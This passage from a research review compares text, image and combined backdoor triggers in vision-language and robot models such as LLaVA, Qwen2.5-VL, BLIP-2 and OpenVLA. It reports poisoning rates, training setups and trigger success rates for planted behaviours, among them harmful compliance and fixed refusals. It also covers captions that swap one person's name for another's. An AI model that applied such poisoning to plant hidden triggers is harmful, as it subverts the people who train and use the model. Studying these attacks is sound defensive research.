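*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark that compares text triggers, image triggers and combinations of the two in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 20,000 ordinary examples plus planted ones, which made up roughly 1 percent of the data. They trained the language model and the projector but kept the image encoder frozen. The planted examples taught one of five behaviours: refusing with a fixed sentence, adding a fixed sentence to a normal answer, complying with a harmful request, calling a car a banana, or describing the Mona Lisa whatever the picture showed.

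The table gives LLaVA's results for the simplest triggers, an unusual word in the question and a small patch on the image. The last three columns are for models trained with both triggers on every planted example.

| Planted behaviour | Trained with word only | Trained with patch only | Trained with both, tested with word | Trained with both, tested with patch | Trained with both, tested with both |
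|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 0% | 99.2% |
| Harmful compliance | 99.7% | 32.3% | 99.9% | 0% | 99.9% |
| "Banana" for a car | 73.0% | 17.1% | 74.2% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Mona Lisa | 98.4% | 0.6% | 98.7% | 0% | 98.7% |

After joint training, the word worked almost as well alone as with the patch, and the patch alone did nothing. Qwen's results were similar, with the patch alone working at most 5.7 percent of the time after joint training. The patch accounts for little of the 32.3 and 17.1 percent in the third column, because the same models showed the behaviour 26.1 and 11.2 percent of the time without it.

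The image mattered more when the planted behaviour concerned what the picture showed. With a different pair of marks, LLaVA called a car a banana 47.7 percent of the time with the text mark alone, 8.3 percent with the image mark alone and 62.5 percent with both. For Qwen, the figures were 37.8, 3.6 and 50.1 percent. The text mark still had the larger effect, but adding the image mark raised the success rate by 12 to 15 percentage points.

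### Could the models have learned the image mark?

LLaVA hadn't learned the patch even when it was the only mark, so the table alone doesn't show that the word displaced the patch. Longer training is a better test. With up to five passes through the data, models trained with the patch alone did learn it for the behaviours that involve fixed text, but models trained with both marks still didn't respond to the patch alone. The shrinking gradient would produce this result, because once the model has learned the word, little error remains from which to learn the patch.

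In a further experiment, the researchers added two copies of each planted example, one with only the text mark and one with only the image mark, both with the normal answer. These copies work like the hard negatives used with CLIP. Because the text mark alone no longer predicts the planted answer, the model has to use the image as well.

For one pair of marks, LLaVA then complied with harmful requests 0.1 percent of the time with the text mark alone and 99.3 percent with both. Qwen learned to need both marks even with the simple word and patch, refusing 9.8 percent of the time with the word alone and 93.6 percent with both. LLaVA did not learn this with the simple pair, refusing 79.1 percent of the time with the word alone and 81.7 percent with both. The researchers conclude that text still dominates, because the text mark alone triggers the behaviour more often than the image mark alone.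 But the image mark was decisive where it raised compliance from 0.1 to 99.3 percent, so these models could use it when the text was no longer enough.

The kind of image mark matters too. A faint overlay across the whole picture, used alone, worked 70 to 97 percent of the time in LLaVA and 30 to 72 percent in Qwen. The share of planted examples was the same one that had been too small for the patch to work. *BackdoorVLM* therefore gives good evidence that a word carries a planted association better than a small patch does, and weaker evidence that text in general does so better than images.

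### Training only the image side

Freezing the image encoder may also have favoured the text, since the encoder couldn't adapt to make the patch easier to detect. The researchers tested the patch alone while training different parts of LLaVA, this time with about 5 percent planted examples:

| Part trained | Refusal | Added sentence | Harmful compliance | "Banana" for a car | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
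| Image encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Training only the image encoder was enough to make the model refuse with the exact planted sentence, even though the language model that wrote the sentence hadn't changed. The encoder must have learned to turn the patch into image tokens that lead the language model to write it. For the Mona Lisa, training the encoder worked much better than training the language model, which makes sense because that behaviour requires different pictures to look like one particular painting. It worked less well for the car, where the model has to replace one object and describe the rest of the scene normally. The researchers didn't repeat the joint-trigger test with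 a trainable encoder, so we don't know how much of the text's advantage came from freezing the encoder.

In the doctoral thesis *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) trained BLIP-2 to include planted text in its captions when a picture carried a mark. The training changed only the adaptor between the model's frozen encoder and frozen language model. There was no text trigger to compete with the mark. On three sets of captioned photographs, the planted text appeared in 97.6 to 99.7 percent of captions for marked pictures, and the rest of the caption remained about as accurate as before.

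Lyu then set 99 percent of the image tokens to zero, keeping only those that contained the mark. The model still wrote the planted text, followed by a generic description of a man in a white shirt. With every image token set to zero, it wrote only the generic description. So a very small part of the image can be enough to trigger the planted text. In models that classify text, Lyu also found attention heads that shifted their attention from a meaningful word, such as "brilliant", to a trigger word when one was present. MMGuard's attention objective is designed to produce a similar shift.

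### Image editors and robots

Text also has an advantage outside recent chat models. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), a planted question word worked 100 percent of the time, while plain coloured patches did much worse. Patches optimised for the model's image detector were far more effective than plain ones. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports average success rates for robot-control models of 66.7 percent with a text trigger, 46.2 percent with a visual one and 58.4 percent with both, so adding the visual trigger to the text one lowered the success rate.

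Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, studied InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They first confirmed that it could learn each mark separately. Image marks worked 61 to 78 percent of the time when trained alone, and text marks 99.6 percent. They then planted both and measured the image mark's contribution as

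$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big]$$

Here $v$ measures how much closer the output is to the planted picture than to the correct one when the image mark $I$, the text mark $T$, both or neither are present. The formula averages the effect of adding the image mark when the text mark is absent and when it is present. If each mark alone raised $v$ from 0 to 0.9 and the two together also gave 0.9, each would get 0.45, so a mark that works alone would still get substantial credit even if the other made it redundant. In the experiments, the image mark contributed between 0.004 and 0.14, and the text mark between 0.74 and 1.00.

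The shrinking gradient can't fully explain this result. In half of the experiments, a third of the planted examples carried only the image mark. The text mark couldn't lower the loss on those examples, yet the image's contribution stayed just as small. The researchers suggest that text gives stronger and more consistent gradients, and that a small mark gets lost among the many dimensions of an image, but they didn't test either idea. The training task may also have contributed, because on clean examples the model had to reproduce the input picture, which would teach it to copy a mark rather than treat it as a command.

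Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, fine-tuned OpenVLA, a robot model, on ten tasks in the same scene. They painted a coloured square on every training image, with a different colour for each task. The square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did, but the model didn't learn to follow it. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the robot completed the instructed task 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a model trained without squares.

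In another set of tasks, where the arrangement of objects identified the task, a model of the same design ignored the instruction. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for a different task, the robot completed that task at most 1 percent of the time and carried on with the task that matched the scene at least 97 percent of the time. Xie and Alanwar attribute both results to what the model had learned in pretraining. It could already follow instructions and recognise arrangements of objects, but it had to learn what the coloured squares meant.

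How strongly a robot model favours the image over the instruction seems to depend on the pretrained model it is built on. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some models followed the angle and did the wrong task, but SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never did. When the researchers replaced its vision-language model and kept the training data the same, it began to make this mistake. They also blocked attention layer by layer in three models. In all three, the image pushed the model towards the wrong task in early layers, and SmolVLA used the instruction most effectively to correct this in later layers.

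The head start could also plausibly explain *BackdoorVLM*'s results. A language model has already learned to respond to individual words in a question, while a meaningless patch in an image has to pass through an encoder that was never trained to pass on information about it.

### Captions that name someone else

Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, make a stronger claim for text. They wanted to stop LLaVA-1.5-7B from learning to identify a person in photographs. They fine-tuned it on pictures of Donald Trump mixed into a general set of captioned images, then asked it who was in 200 other pictures of him. In their most effective method, a language model rewrote the captions to remove Trump's name and insert Joe Biden's. The table shows how often the model identified Trump correctly, by the number of altered samples:

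| Training samples | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct captions, clean images | 97% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Correct captions, adversarial noise | 98.5% | 97.5% | 85.5% | 64% | 54% |
| Captions with both names | 93.5% | 94.5% | 91% | 84% | 63% |
| Captions with only Biden's name | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.5% | 27% |
| Only Biden's name, plus noise | 81.5% | 63.5% | 54.5% | 41.5% | 18% |

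With 100 samples, accuracy stayed at 95 percent or above for all three older methods that Yi and colleagues tested. All three add noise to the images, and one, multi-step error minimisation, also adds a text trigger. Captions with both names had little effect, so the true name had to be removed.

The results were similar for eleven pairs of film stars, with 70 samples each. Captions that named only the other actor reduced identification to zero for ten pairs and to 51.1 percent for the eleventh.

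But this is not a fair comparison of text with images, because changing the name changes the answer that the model learns to give. For a picture $x$ of Trump, the two methods lead the model to minimise different losses:

$$-\ln p(\text{Biden}\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\ln p(\text{Trump}\mid x+\delta)$$

The first loss is ordinary training on a wrong label, so the model needs no shortcut, and the better it learns the face, the more reliably it gives the wrong name. With the second loss, the noise $\delta$ has to keep the model from learning the correct label for a face that LLaVA may well have recognized already. A fairer test would keep the answers the same and compare a mark in the image with a mark in the question, as *BackdoorVLM* does.

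The noise made the edited captions less effective in every case with ten or more samples, and for ten of the eleven pairs of actors. This is probably because the noise gave the model another feature to link to the wrong name. If the model learned that a face *with noise* belongs to Biden, it could still recognise Trump in a clean picture. Testing the same models on noisy pictures would show whether this happened. With only five samples, the noise made the edited captions slightly more effective, perhaps because the model hadn't yet learned to detect it.

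A score of zero doesn't show how specific the false link is, either. The main test used only pictures of Trump, so a model that called everyone Biden would get the same score. Testing the model on pictures of Biden and other people would show whether the false link is limited to Trump.

A sentence about Biden may be true by itself, but it is false as a caption for a picture of Trump. Yi and colleagues say that their captions are factually accurate and contain no misinformation, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of the link as a "false association". Such captions would mislead readers as well as models, and a model trained on them could attribute one person's actions to another. This limits the method's use for news outlets and anyone else who needs correct captions.

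### Why the image mattered more in MMGuard

MMGuard leaves the correct answer in place, so its results are easier to compare with those for image noise than with those for renamed captions. *BackdoorVLM* measures whether a planted trigger produces a particular answer when it is present, whereas MMGuard measures whether the model does worse when the noise and the trigger are absent. A model could respond strongly to a trigger word and still learn nearly everything else in the data, so a word that works very well as a trigger could still protect the data poorly.

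The marks also differ. MMGuard optimises its noise for each picture and spreads it across the whole image, so it resembles the overlays that worked well in *BackdoorVLM* more than the small patch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the noise provides most of the training signal and the trigger helps activate it.

Their tests of stronger cleaning methods fit this view only loosely. Purifying the images reduced MMGuard's effect to about 4 points of accuracy. Having a language model paraphrase or normalise the questions left an effect of roughly 3 to 8 points. But paraphrasing removed only part of the trigger, so the smaller change may partly reflect incomplete cleaning.
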